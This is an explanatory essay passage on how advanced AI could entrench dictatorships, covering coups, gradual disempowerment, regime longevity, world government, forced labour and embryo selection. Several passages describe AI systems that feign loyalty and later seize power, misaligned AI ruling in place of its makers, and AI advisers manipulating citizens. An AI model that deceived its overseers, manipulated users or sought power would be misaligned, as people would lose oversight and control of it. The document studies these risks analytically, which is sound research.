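Requiring AI to obey the law also wouldn't protect people from bad laws. Law-abiding AI would have enforced South Africa's pass laws and carried out the sterilisation orders that Germany's courts issued in the 1930s. Anthropic's rule covers more because it refers to illegitimate power instead of illegal acts, but it leaves AI to decide what counts as legitimate. Many people would be uneasy about a machine that could overrule an elected government on that question.

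A ruler should be uneasy too, because his AI might obey nobody, including him. Davidson and colleagues accept that if developers fail to give AI the goals they intend, someone might stage a coup with systems that only pretend to be loyal, and rule until the systems take power for themselves. That prospect would deter a careful plotter who knew about it. But openly disobedient AI would be useless for a coup, so the plotters most likely to go ahead are those whose AI seems perfectly loyal.

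### A state that no longer needs its people

The economic version of the argument does not require a coup. Modern states depend on their people for taxes, soldiers and skilled work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence made states more responsive to their people. A state that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Those reasons would weaken if AI did the work, generated the tax revenue and provided security.

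The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson gave the best-known account of the bargain in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). They argue that elites extended the vote largely to avoid revolution. Promises of money were not enough, because the elite could break them once the threat of revolt had passed. The vote gave poorer people a lasting way to enforce the deal.

In the simplest form of their model, poor people gain from a revolution if the share of national income that goes to the rich (θ) is larger than the share that a revolution would destroy (μ). If the rich receive 40% and a revolution would destroy 30%, the poor would have 70% of the old income to divide instead of 60%.

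If AI replaces workers, more income goes to whoever owns the machines, so θ rises and people have more reason to revolt. But the model also assumes that any revolution the poor attempt will succeed, and an automated army could make that false. People might then have strong reason to revolt but no means of doing so, and the elite would have no reason to offer them anything.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a related problem "the intelligence curse". Their 2025 essay series of that name compares states that will live off AI with states that live off oil. They expect a state that lives off AI to stop educating people for jobs that no longer exist and supporting them when they are unemployed, because it gets no return from doing so. This would be a large change for the United States, where individual income taxes and payroll taxes brought in about 84% of federal revenue in 2024, much of it from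 wages. In an earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine worries less about inequality of money than about society having less incentive to care about people in general, and about those who already have power becoming harder to displace.

The evidence from oil is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross reported in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and stayed one. One commenter on *The Intelligence Curse*, which contrasts Norway with the Congo, objects that the two countries differ in too many ways to show what effect good institutions had. The Gulf oil monarchies give their citizens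 few political rights but generous benefits, so a state that doesn't need its people's taxes may still look after them. But even these states depend on human soldiers, officials and migrant workers, and no country has ever run with almost none of them, so there is no direct example of what would happen.

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence without anyone trying to take it from them. Companies adopt AI because their competitors do, and governments adopt it to save money and keep up with rival states. Each decision can be sensible, and each AI system can do exactly what its operators ask. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI to recommend laws, draft them and interpret existing ones, until the laws had little to do with what voters wanted. Training AI to refuse to take part in a coup would not prevent this, because it could happen without one.

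This process could also weaken rulers, and it need not end in totalitarianism. People might keep their private freedoms in a country they no longer influence, but they would have little to bargain with if someone later wanted to take them away.

The usual answer is that voters could tax the owners of AI and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people living on state payments would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. This may be too gloomy. Retired people do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. But pensioners are a minority with working children, and human officials still count their votes and carry out the results. Votes might give less protection to a whole population that the state could safely ignore. People would have the best chance of securing a share of the income, or limits on automated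 armies, while employers and governments still needed them.

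## Could such a regime last indefinitely?

No totalitarian regime has yet lasted a hundred years. 80,000 Hours attributes the end of past ones to some mix of defeat by other states, resistance at home and failed succession. Even a ruler with a loyal automated army would have rivals abroad and would eventually die. To last for many centuries, his regime would have to keep avoiding all three causes of collapse.

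### How long dictatorships have lasted

The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz compiled a dataset of 280 autocratic regimes that held power at some time between 1946 and 2010. They treat a regime as the same one for as long as the same group stays in control, even if the leader changes. Frantz's book *Authoritarianism* (2018) gives these averages for the period since 1946:

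| Who controls the regime | Average duration |
|---|---|
| A dominant party | 26 years |
| One leader personally | 11 years |
| The armed forces | 7 years |

Among totalitarian regimes, the Soviet Communists held power for 74 years, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. Some monarchies have lasted far longer. The Al Said family, for example, has ruled Oman since the 1740s. When an autocracy falls, another often replaces it. Geddes and her colleagues found that such changes made up about half of all regime changes.

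If a regime's risk of falling is the same every year, an average life of 26 years means a risk of about 3.8% a year. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, a regime would need to cut that risk to about 0.07% a year, one fifty-fifth of the original level. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need to cut the risk to about one in 1.4 million a year.

The risk need not be that low at the start. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), which 80,000 Hours calls the most extensive discussion it has seen, suggests that a regime could first secure a few decades of stability and use them to work out how to get more. If the risk starts at 4% a year and halves every 20 years, the regime has about a one in five chance of never falling. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether a regime could keep halving its risk. But the example shows how a dictatorship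 could become permanent even if nobody could make it permanent when it began.

The averages don't show what brings dictators down. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted how 303 dictators since the Second World War lost power by unconstitutional means:

| Cause | Dictators |
|---|---|
| Coup | 205 |
| Popular uprising | 32 |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 |
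| Assassination | 20 |
| Foreign intervention | 16 |

Two-thirds of the dictators who fell were removed by coups, so AI that replaced soldiers and officials would reduce a dictator's greatest danger. Uprisings and public pressure account for another fifth. Existing surveillance hasn't reliably found unknown opponents, so protests could still surprise a ruler. But even a surprise uprising could fail if AI soldiers never hesitated to shoot.

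Of the dictators who were removed from power, only about one in twenty were removed by foreign intervention. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge regime, but both had attacked their neighbours first. A dictatorship that doesn't attack other countries is at less risk from them.

### Could AI remove foreign rivals?

80,000 Hours suggests that a state with far better AI than its rivals could conquer them, or threaten them until they obeyed. The lead might come from economic growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give a toy example in which growth itself keeps speeding up. Two economies follow the same curve, *E* = *e*^(*t*²), but one is ahead by one unit of time. At time *t* the leader's economy is larger by a factor of

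*e*^((*t*+1)² − *t*²) = *e*^(2*t*+1)

The leader's economy is then about 20 times as large as the other at *t* = 1 and about 150 times as large at *t* = 2. Under ordinary exponential growth, *E* = *e*^*t*, the same head start would keep the leader's economy about 2.7 times as large, however long the two economies grew.

In the example, the follower never copies or attacks the leader, but real rivals do both. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and it did not use that time to subdue its rival. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves warn that a power about to lose its position might go to war while it still could. Nuclear weapons would also let a poorer state deter a richer one, unless the richer one developed a reliable missile defence.

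A report from RAND, an American research institute, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AI that becomes lasting, self-reinforcing dominance. A temporary lead would be much less useful to someone who wanted to rule forever, because that person would have to use it to gain control over rivals before they caught up.

### The succession problem

The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of every god but Aten, the sun disc, and gave his monuments names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, Egyptians gradually went back to the old gods and demolished many of the monuments.

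A dictator's death rarely ends his regime, however. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that the regime survived in 92% of the 79 cases between 1946 and 2014 in which a dictator died in office. But the regime often behaves differently afterwards. Stalin's successors released most of his political prisoners and denounced him, and Mao's successors allowed private business, though the Communist Party stayed in power in both countries. Finnveden and colleagues cite Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in both. Succession is therefore a greater obstacle to keeping a regime totalitarian than to keeping it in power.

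One way for a regime to last indefinitely would be for its ruler to stop ageing, which AI might make possible by speeding up medical research. But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would then rule for only four more years, because most dictators lose power some other way before they die of old age.

Longer life would matter more to a ruler who had already removed the other threats to his rule. Suppose a dictator has an 8% chance each year of being overthrown and a 2% chance of dying of old age. On average he rules for 10 years. Ending ageing alone would raise that to 12.5 years, while ending the threat of overthrow alone would raise it to 50. If he ended both, he would rule indefinitely, because the example includes no other way for him to lose power.

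The ruler might instead leave power to an AI system that pursued his goals after his death.

### How a ruler's goals might survive him

Finnveden and colleagues assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, defining it as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They ask whether an institution run by such systems could pursue fixed goals for millions of years.

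Such a regime would first have to record its goals in enough detail to settle new questions. Written texts do this poorly, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, what they would have thought about a new technology. A ruler could spend years discussing difficult cases with an AI system until it could predict his answers. If scientists ever learn to simulate a whole human brain, he could leave a working copy of his own.

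The institution would then have to keep the record intact. It could store several copies in different places, compare them regularly and replace any that differed from the majority. If each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of damage between yearly checks, independent of the others, the chance that most copies are damaged in the same year is about three in a million with three copies and one in 100 million with five. Five copies would therefore have about a 1% chance of failing in a million years, and a few more would make the risk negligible.

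A perfect record helps the ruler only if the systems acting on it share his goals. Nobody yet knows how to ensure this, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that misaligned AI might rule instead. They think the problem would be easier for a ruler without rivals. He would need only human-level AI, and with nobody racing him he could run slow, resource-intensive checks. He might also settle for systems that mostly shared his goals, since his human heirs would probably share them less.

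The systems' goals might still change as they learned about the world, as people's do. Error correction can't prevent this, because a computer can carry out its program perfectly and still reach a new conclusion. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions:

- For important decisions, start up fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently, and let them discuss the question.
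- Regularly reset ordinary systems to a state that testers have already checked.
- Have copies that have learned less supervise those that have learned more.
- Keep the systems away from any subject that repeatedly makes them disagree.

In the extreme, the institution could stop all philosophical and technological progress, so that its AI systems would never have to handle a question their maker had not considered.

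The last requirement is enforcement. Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning a human-level AI system to watch each person. They estimate that renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion people would have cost $700 trillion, about seven times the world's annual output. There were also nowhere near enough chips. If computing became 100 times cheaper, the annual cost would fall to $7 trillion. Simpler software could also do most of the watching for far less.

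They doubt that a regime would need to watch everyone so closely. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space to found one. It would have little reason to control what people said, because its own AI systems would stay loyal whatever the public thought.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that all this is feasible, not that it is likely. They assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. They consider their arguments about storing goals and defeating opponents solid, but are less sure about making AI share those goals and keeping it from drifting. They are most confident that a regime could last for millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by stagnating.

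Even a ruler who cared only about his own lifetime might take the first steps toward a regime that could last indefinitely. If AI greatly sped up invention and conflict, he could face centuries' worth of upheaval before he died, and he would need unusually stable institutions to survive it. Once he had built them, making them last much longer might take little extra effort.

Rulers might also lock in their power by agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two countries that program their automated armies to obey a treaty, or build "treaty bots" to enforce it. The treaty could stay in force even if both governments came to regret it. Such a treaty could prevent wars, but two dictators could also use one to guarantee each other's rule, and no successor could withdraw. A single ruler could make a similar commitment, for example by building a system that would retaliate against any attack even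 if doing so harmed his own country.

### Reasons to doubt that it would last

Stored goals still need interpreting. Suppose a dictator's last order is to keep his party in power, and a century later the party wants to merge with another one. The order doesn't settle whether the merged party would still be his. Copies of a stored mind might disagree depending on how they were asked.

Finnveden and colleagues would leave such questions to a central group of interpreters whose answers every other system accepted. The group might give the wrong answer, but it would prevent a split, and a regime needs consistent answers more than correct ones. A mistake wouldn't necessarily help the ruler's subjects, who could be just as trapped under a machine that misinterpreted his wishes.

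New inventions have often upset old orders. Farming favoured more hierarchical societies, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a regime with an overwhelming lead could adopt any useful invention before its opponents gained much from it. This is convincing for weapons, but less so for ideas that might change the goals of the regime's own systems. For that reason, Finnveden and colleagues consider a complete halt to progress. A country with rivals can't safely halt progress. Japan, for example, had almost given up guns during its long isolation, but rearmed after American warships arrived in 1853.

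Factions could also form among the ruler's AI systems. Ottoman sultans recruited their Janissary soldiers as boys and cut them off from their families to make them loyal only to the sultan. But in 1622 the Janissaries deposed and killed Sultan Osman II. Copies of one AI system should have fewer conflicting interests than soldiers, but Finnveden and colleagues warn that copies of a human mind might fight one another because each would want its own happiness.

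Making all the systems identical creates a different weakness, because they would share any hidden flaw. A majority vote can correct a fault in one copy but not one in all of them. A hacker who found such a flaw might disable the whole regime at once. Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about whether a dominant institution could protect itself from destruction.

There is also no historical example of an institution lasting many centuries unchanged. The Catholic Church has kept its scriptures for well over a thousand years, but it once condemned lending at interest and now has a bank. Finnveden and colleagues respond that institutions changed because of invasions, deaths, rebellions and new technology, and that AI could remove these causes. If so, the historical record is weak evidence against a permanent regime.

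A regime run by AI could fail in ways that no human institution has, and nobody could test one for a thousand years before relying on it. The argument that such a regime could outlive its founder by several decades is therefore much stronger than the argument that it could last a million years.

### One country, a bloc or the whole world

80,000 Hours considers permanent dictatorship in one country separately from world dictatorship, though discussions often treat the two as the same. A government in one large country could entrench itself with technology it had bought, copied or stolen, even if other countries stayed free. Its subjects might have no more hope than people under a world dictatorship. But outsiders could still impose sanctions, shelter refugees, arm rebels or invade, and the regime would have to keep up with them. Such pressure would not guarantee the regime's fall. North Korea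 has faced foreign pressure for decades, and its nuclear weapons now make an invasion extremely dangerous.

A bloc of such states would be harder to weaken from outside. Its members could share surveillance technology, return one another's fugitives and send troops to put down revolts, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. But allied dictatorships can also turn against each other. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and communist Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in 1979. Even if dictatorships divided the whole world among themselves, each would still be at risk from the others.

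A world regime would have no outside enemies, and its subjects could not flee abroad or see that people elsewhere lived better. It could also become poor and backward without a rival exploiting its weakness. It could therefore choose to stagnate, which would be dangerous for any other regime but may be the surest way to stop an AI system's goals from drifting.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two ways a world government might arise. A country or coalition could become more powerful than everyone else combined, or the major powers could agree to govern the world together to manage dangerous technology and avoid an arms race.

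### The dispute over world government

Caplan argued at Econlib in 2008 that even a peaceful move to world government, made to prevent global catastrophes, could easily prepare the way for totalitarianism, which he considers the greater threat. He thinks the history of totalitarianism shows that moderation and inaction are underrated. 80,000 Hours shares part of this worry, because a faction could take over a global institution from within, much as totalitarian parties have taken over democratic countries, and use that institution's powers to rule everyone.

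The legal scholar Ilya Somin, in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that even a democratic world government would be dangerous, because people it harmed could not escape by moving to another country. He also expects voters to know even less about its work than they do about their national government's.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the main argument on the other side in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn might also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

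His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of a "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. Three things make up the default condition:

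- States can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve serious coordination problems between states.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

If anyone could build a nuclear bomb at home, punishing the builders afterwards would be no use. Police in every country would have to stop nearly every attempt in advance. Bostrom therefore thinks surviving some technologies could require extremely effective preventive policing and a global authority to make sure no country neglected it. He describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious.

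People sometimes cite Bostrom's paper as a call for a global surveillance state, which 80,000 Hours calls a mistake. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, he argues, people have a reason to want stronger policing and global governance, but they would still have to weigh that reason against the dangers, including that a bad ideology might capture a world government and never allow an alternative. Caplan and Bostrom therefore agree about much of the danger.

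Bostrom and Caplan differ mainly on which risk is worse. Bostrom's argument is strongest if destructive technology becomes so cheap that a single country's failure to police it could endanger everyone. If such weapons stay difficult to make, treaties and national police forces might be enough, and Caplan's warning carries more weight. A system that searched only for dangerous weapons wouldn't be totalitarian, but whoever controlled it could use its cameras to search for dissidents.

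Finnveden and colleagues describe a possible compromise, an institution that resists every change except those people want to keep possible, such as changes made by voting. This institution could prevent violent takeovers and still let voters change its policies and leaders. But if AI systems did the policing, voters would also need a way to make those systems obey the result of an election that their commanders had lost.

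## Enslavement: would a ruler with AI still want human labour?

A ruler who could hold power indefinitely might force people to work, as past rulers and landowners often did. AI could make forced labour more attractive by making it cheaper to guard people and catch those who run away. But it could also reduce the need for forced labour, because a ruler has little reason to force someone to dig a ditch if a robot will dig it for less.

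Few people have written directly about AI and human enslavement. Most writers on AI and power assume that human labour will lose its value, then discuss the political consequences. Economists who study slavery and serfdom have a better account of when forced labour is profitable, but they developed it to explain farms, plantations and mines.

### Why force pays when workers are scarce

Russian peasants were free to move in 1550, but a century later they were serfs, tied to their landlords. *The Causes of Slavery* (Domar, 1969) attributes the change to a shortage of workers. Moscow was fighting long wars and paid its soldiers in land. But land was plentiful and peasants kept leaving for newly conquered territory, so an estate was worth little without people to work it.

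Suppose a peasant can grow 10 sacks of grain on free land. A landlord has to pay him 10 sacks to stay, which leaves the landlord nothing. If the government forbids the peasant to leave and he needs 5 sacks to live on, the landlord can take the other 5. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together, although any two can. The American North had free land and free farmers, so it had no large class of landowners who didn't work.

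Domar argued that when workers are plentiful, owning them "becomes pointless", because a free man will work for little more than it costs to feed a slave. He did not think new technology would always make slavery less worthwhile. The cotton gin, a machine for cleaning cotton, made American slavery much more profitable. Sheep farming in medieval England may have had the opposite effect, because sheep need land but few workers. AI could have either effect. If it took over design and management while robots remained scarce, human manual labour might become more valuable, as it did after the cotton gin. Cheap robots would instead reduce the need for workers, as sheep farming may have done.

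The theory fits England badly. The Black Death killed a large part of the population after 1348 and made labour scarce, yet serfdom did not return. Domar admitted that he had no good economic explanation. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* recounts historians' argument that the shortage helped English peasants by giving them better places to go.

### How much force an employer uses

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) presents a model in which a shortage of workers can increase or reduce coercion. An employer decides how much to spend on force, which includes weapons, guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that side with him. A worker who runs away gets whatever she can find elsewhere, minus the harm the employer can do to her first. The more harm he can threaten, the worse the terms she will accept.

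The employer can't dictate how hard she works, so he pays her when the work succeeds and may punish her when it fails. Let *a* be the chance of success, which rises with her effort. An extra unit of force lets him cut her pay for success by one unit, so on average it saves him *a*. In a simple case where *g* units of force cost him η*g*²/2, his best choice is

*g* = *a*/η

If *a* is 0.5 and η is 1, he uses half a unit of force. If surveillance cut η to 0.25, he would use two units even if she worked no harder. In the full model, he would also make her work harder.

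A coerced worker's effort and the force used against her both increase with the gap between what her successful work is worth to the employer and what she could get elsewhere. After the Black Death, serfs in western Europe could flee to cities, which narrowed the gap. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that in eastern Europe, where serfdom grew harsher, the loss of population did more to raise grain prices than to improve peasants' alternatives.

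AI would probably lower both the value of work and what workers could get elsewhere. Suppose that successful work is worth 10 and life elsewhere is worth 6. If automation cuts the value of work to 7 and the value of life elsewhere to 2, the gap grows from 4 to 5, so employers use more force even though the work is worth less to them. The gap can't keep growing for long, because once people's alternatives are about as bad as they can get, any further fall in the value of their work narrows it.

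Close monitoring might make matters worse. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that if an employer could dictate effort, his use of force would no longer depend on prices or on the worker's alternatives. In the simple case above, he would use 1/η units of force, twice as much as before, because force would save him money whether or not the work succeeded. Workers with better alternatives would then lose some of the protection those alternatives give them.

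The model also suggests that force works badly in skilled jobs. Coerced workers have little reason to learn skills that make them more valuable to their present employer, because he would then use more force on them. A ruler might therefore struggle to enslave the engineers who maintained his machines. But Stalin's government set up prison design offices, and the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev developed a successful bomber in one of them.

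### A worked example in three stages

The two effects of AI need not arrive together. Robots have lagged well behind software, so surveillance could become very cheap while physical work still needed people. A ruler's yearly gain from one forced labourer is

gain = output − subsistence − guarding cost

The figures below are invented.

| | Today | Cheap surveillance, scarce robots | Cheap robots |
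|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $10,000 | $10,000 | $1,500 |
| Subsistence | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Guarding cost | $6,000 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Gain | $1,000 | $6,000 | −$2,000 |

In the last stage, the value of a person's output falls because it can't exceed the cost of having a robot do the same work. The incentive to force people to work is therefore strongest in the middle stage. If a forced labourer works 2,000 hours a year and costs $4,000 a year to feed and guard, the middle stage ends when a robot can do the same work for less than $2 an hour. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that humanoid robots could eventually become that cheap, but nobody knows how long it would take.

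Domar compared the gain from force with the gain from hiring, since force is worthwhile to the ruler only if it brings him more. Suppose a free worker, being better motivated, produces $14,000 and earns $12,000, which leaves the employer $2,000. The ruler would then do better to hire people today, but to use force in the middle stage, when it would bring him $6,000.

But that comparison assumes wages stay high. If software put millions of office workers out of work and they competed for manual jobs, the wage might fall to $5,000. A hired worker would then bring in $9,000, and the ruler would have no economic reason to enslave anyone. The middle stage is dangerous only if physical workers stay scarce, for example because the ruler wants to build power stations and weapons faster than people will volunteer to build them.

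The last stage also depends on the cost of keeping people alive. If robots cut that cost to $1,000, the ruler would break even, and a small change in any of the figures could make forced labour profitable again. 80,000 Hours also raises the concern that, if AI systems deserve moral consideration, an oppressive state might wrong them by using them in ways that made them suffer.

### Forced labour today

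The standard estimate of forced labour comes from *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022), by the International Labour Organization (a United Nations agency), the campaign group Walk Free and the International Organization for Migration. It puts the number of people in forced labour on any given day in 2021 at 27.6 million, or 3.5 in every thousand people, up 2.7 million from 2016. This is still the latest global estimate, and it may be too low. In The Standard's *269,000 Kenyans estimated to be living in modern slavery*, Bukeni Waruzi of the group Free the Slaves warns that many victims never appear in statistics.

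Private employers and criminals account for 86% of the total. Few of them run anything like a guarded plantation. Their most common method is to withhold wages, so workers stay for fear of losing what they have earned. Cheap surveillance would save these employers little. It would be more useful to a government that wanted to hold people in camps or stop a whole region's workers from leaving.

The ILO also estimates that private forced labour makes $236 billion a year in profit, nearly $173 billion of it from sexual exploitation, according to CTV News. Divided among the victims counted in 2021, that is about $27,000 a year for each person in sexual exploitation and $3,600 for each of the others. Robots are more likely to replace the farm and building workers among those others than people whose exploiters sell access to a human body.

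Scam centres may be the first place to see whether AI replaces forced labourers. Gangs hold people in compounds and make them defraud strangers online, which is the kind of work a language model can do. 24.kg's *Number of human trafficking victims rises in Central Asia*, a news report on the 2026 Global Report on Trafficking in Persons, says recruiters receive between $500 and $7,000 for each person they deliver. The gangs were evidently still paying for people after language models became cheap. They may need humans for video calls and bank accounts, or may just be slow to change. A fall in those payments would suggest that software was replacing the captives, though it would not show what the gangs did with them afterwards.

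Governments impose forced labour on about 3.9 million people. More than half of these cases are abuses of compulsory prison labour, about a quarter are abuses of conscription, and 17% are forced work for economic development or work beyond normal civic duties.

### Labour transfers in Xinjiang

China's "poverty alleviation through labour transfer" programme moves Uyghurs and other minorities into jobs in Xinjiang and elsewhere in the country. In January 2026, independent United Nations experts described a persistent pattern of alleged state-imposed forced labour. They said the coercion was often so severe that it might amount to forcible transfer or to enslavement as a crime against humanity (OHCHR, *UN experts alarmed by reports of forced labour*, 2026).

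The Chinese government denies this. In a 2020 white paper, it said that workers in Xinjiang choose their jobs freely, sign contracts and earn more than before. Its foreign ministry has repeatedly called the allegations lies.

People who accept a job because they think refusing could put them in a camp are working under threat, even if they have a contract and a wage. The police don't need to guard each factory worker if the surveillance platform can flag anyone who leaves. Outsiders can't interview these workers freely, so nobody has a reliable count of how many would have refused. *Four Years After Landmark UN Assessment, Uyghur Forced Labour Persists* (2026), from the Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region, claims that state-imposed forced labour has intensified since 2022, but the coalition is a campaign group and the Chinese government rejects its account.

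A shortage of workers doesn't explain the transfers very well, since Chinese officials describe many of the people they move as surplus rural labour. Factories gain cheap and steady workers, but critics think the government mainly wants to break up Uyghur communities and assimilate their members. If the critics are right, the government would still have a reason to coerce these workers even if the economy no longer needed them.

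### What could happen to people a ruler doesn't need

A ruler with cheap robots might leave his subjects alone, or even look after them. They could no longer bargain by withholding their work, so how he treated them would depend largely on what he wanted.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* considers a future in which AI creates so much wealth that most people live better than the very richest do today. They would live this well only if the powerful allowed it. Growth would at least make generosity cheap. Giving 100 million people $3,000 each a year costs $300 billion, which is 10% of a $3 trillion economy but only 1% of a $30 trillion one. Growth would also make it easier to punish people through their allowance, because officials could stop one person's payments without harming production.

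**Confinement or expulsion.** South Africa's apartheid government both confined and expelled people. It wanted African workers in the cities but not their dependants or people too old to work, and it sent many of those it considered surplus to impoverished "homelands". The Surplus People Project, a group of South African researchers, estimated that the state forcibly moved about 3.5 million people between 1960 and 1983. Domar's older example is of sixteenth-century English landlords who turned farmland into sheep pasture and pushed out the people who had worked it. A ruler would have little economic reason to confine people he didn't need, since he would have to pay for food and guards. He might do it anyway if he feared a revolt or wanted their land.

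80,000 Hours warns that a small group with unchecked power could commit atrocities. It accepts that secure rulers would have less need for repression, but they could still act out of spite or fanaticism. The Nazi killing of disabled patients is the more worrying precedent, because they posed no threat to the regime. Officials treated them as a burden, and the same reasoning could apply to anyone unable to earn a living.

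People might also fall into fixed ranks according to which AI they could use. In an imaginary scenario from 80,000 Hours, people with connections to a ruling council or the main AI companies have the most advanced systems, while most citizens get limited consumer versions. The gap reinforces itself, because when citizens ask their AI advisers about a merger that would increase the companies' power, the advisers persuade them that it serves the national interest. People in the upper rank would also make better investments and win more disputes, and they could pass their access on to their children.

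The people running the computers could remove such a rank in a moment, unlike a genetic one. That would make it less permanent for any one family but a better tool of discipline. It would also be hard to maintain if several companies competed to sell good AI to everyone, and 80,000 Hours thinks such competition could make people more equal.

None of these writers predicts that a ruler would enslave a whole population for its labour. They worry more that he could safely ignore people, and a ruler who keeps no slaves could still neglect, exile or murder them.

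### Slavery for its own sake

The calculations so far cover only slaves' labour, but owners have also wanted slaves for domination and status. The sociologist Orlando Patterson, in *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), compared slavery across dozens of societies and defined it by violent domination, dishonour and the loss of family ties, without mentioning work. In many of those societies slaves added little to production, and their main value was the honour they brought their masters.

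Domar also allowed that owners might keep slaves for prestige after slavery had stopped being profitable, though he saw this as a relic of more profitable times. Russian writers of the early nineteenth century usually described a landowner's position by the number of "souls", or male serfs, that he owned, and seldom mentioned the size of his estate.

The calculation in the example changes if the ruler also values status. A robot can cook his dinner and clean his house, but it can't give him the satisfaction of making a person do it. With cheap robots he loses $2,000 a year on each forced labourer, so he will keep one if the pleasure or prestige is worth more than that to him. Someone who owns an automated economy could easily afford the loss.

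A ruler who wanted only prestige probably wouldn't enslave everyone, because a few thousand servants would be enough to impress visitors. Ideology could lead a ruler to enslave far more people. The Khmer Rouge wanted to remake society, so they emptied Cambodia's cities and forced teachers and shopkeepers to work in the fields, although many had never farmed and the country went hungry. A ruler with similar aims could force people to work even if robots did the job better.

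## Eugenics: what AI adds to choosing and editing human genes

A ruler who no longer needed his subjects' work might still want to influence which children are born. A DNA test can now identify the healthy carriers of recessive genes whom the old sterilisation programmes missed. If every couple at risk of passing on a recessive condition tested their embryos and implanted only unaffected ones, almost nobody in the next generation would have it. Voluntary testing of prospective parents, done without AI, has nearly eliminated Tay-Sachs disease among Ashkenazi Jews in North America since the 1970s.

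But thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence and temperament, and AI might matter more there. The argument runs:

1. AI makes it easier to predict traits from genes and to design tools that edit genes.
2. Choosing or editing embryos becomes cheap enough for large numbers of people.
3. Either a state compels people to do it, or rich parents buy it and others can't afford it.
4. Children inherit the resulting advantages, which harden into hereditary rank.

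Bill Drexel presents much of this argument in *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming* (The New Atlantis, 2025). He considers genetic engineering a more concrete danger than AI systems with minds of their own, and expects AI to do for genetics what calculus did for physics.

### How a polygenic score works

A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Capalbo, de Wert and colleagues (2024), in *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, explain how researchers build such scores and how clinics apply them to embryos:

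1. Researchers collect DNA from hundreds of thousands of people whose health or traits they have also recorded.
2. They check millions of places where people's DNA commonly differs, to see whether one version goes with more of the trait.
3. They give each version a weight that reflects the strength of the link. To score a person, they multiply the number of copies of each version by its weight and add up the results.
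4. A couple has in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Five to seven days after fertilisation, the clinic removes a few cells from each embryo.
5. A laboratory reads the DNA in those cells and calculates each embryo's scores, and the couple or clinic chooses which embryo to implant.

Suppose only three variants mattered, worth +0.3, +0.2 and −0.1 IQ points per copy. An embryo with two copies of the first and one of the second would score 0.8. One with a single copy of the first and two of the third would score 0.1. Real scores add up thousands of variants in the same way.

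Most of the variants in a polygenic score don't cause the trait. They tend to be inherited with a nearby variant that does, and usually nobody knows which one. The score can still be used to choose between embryos, but this is a serious problem for editing them, because changing a variant that doesn't cause the trait won't affect it.

### How much embryo selection can achieve

The average gain from implanting the top-scoring embryo, compared with picking one at random, is roughly

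gain = σ × E(*n*) × √(*R*²/2)

- σ is the standard deviation of the trait, which is 15 points for IQ.
- *n* is the number of embryos.
- E(*n*) is how far the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. For 10 embryos it is about 1.54.
- *R*² is the share of the differences between people in the whole population that the score accounts for.

The formula divides *R*² by 2 because genetic variation among full siblings is only about half of that in the whole population.

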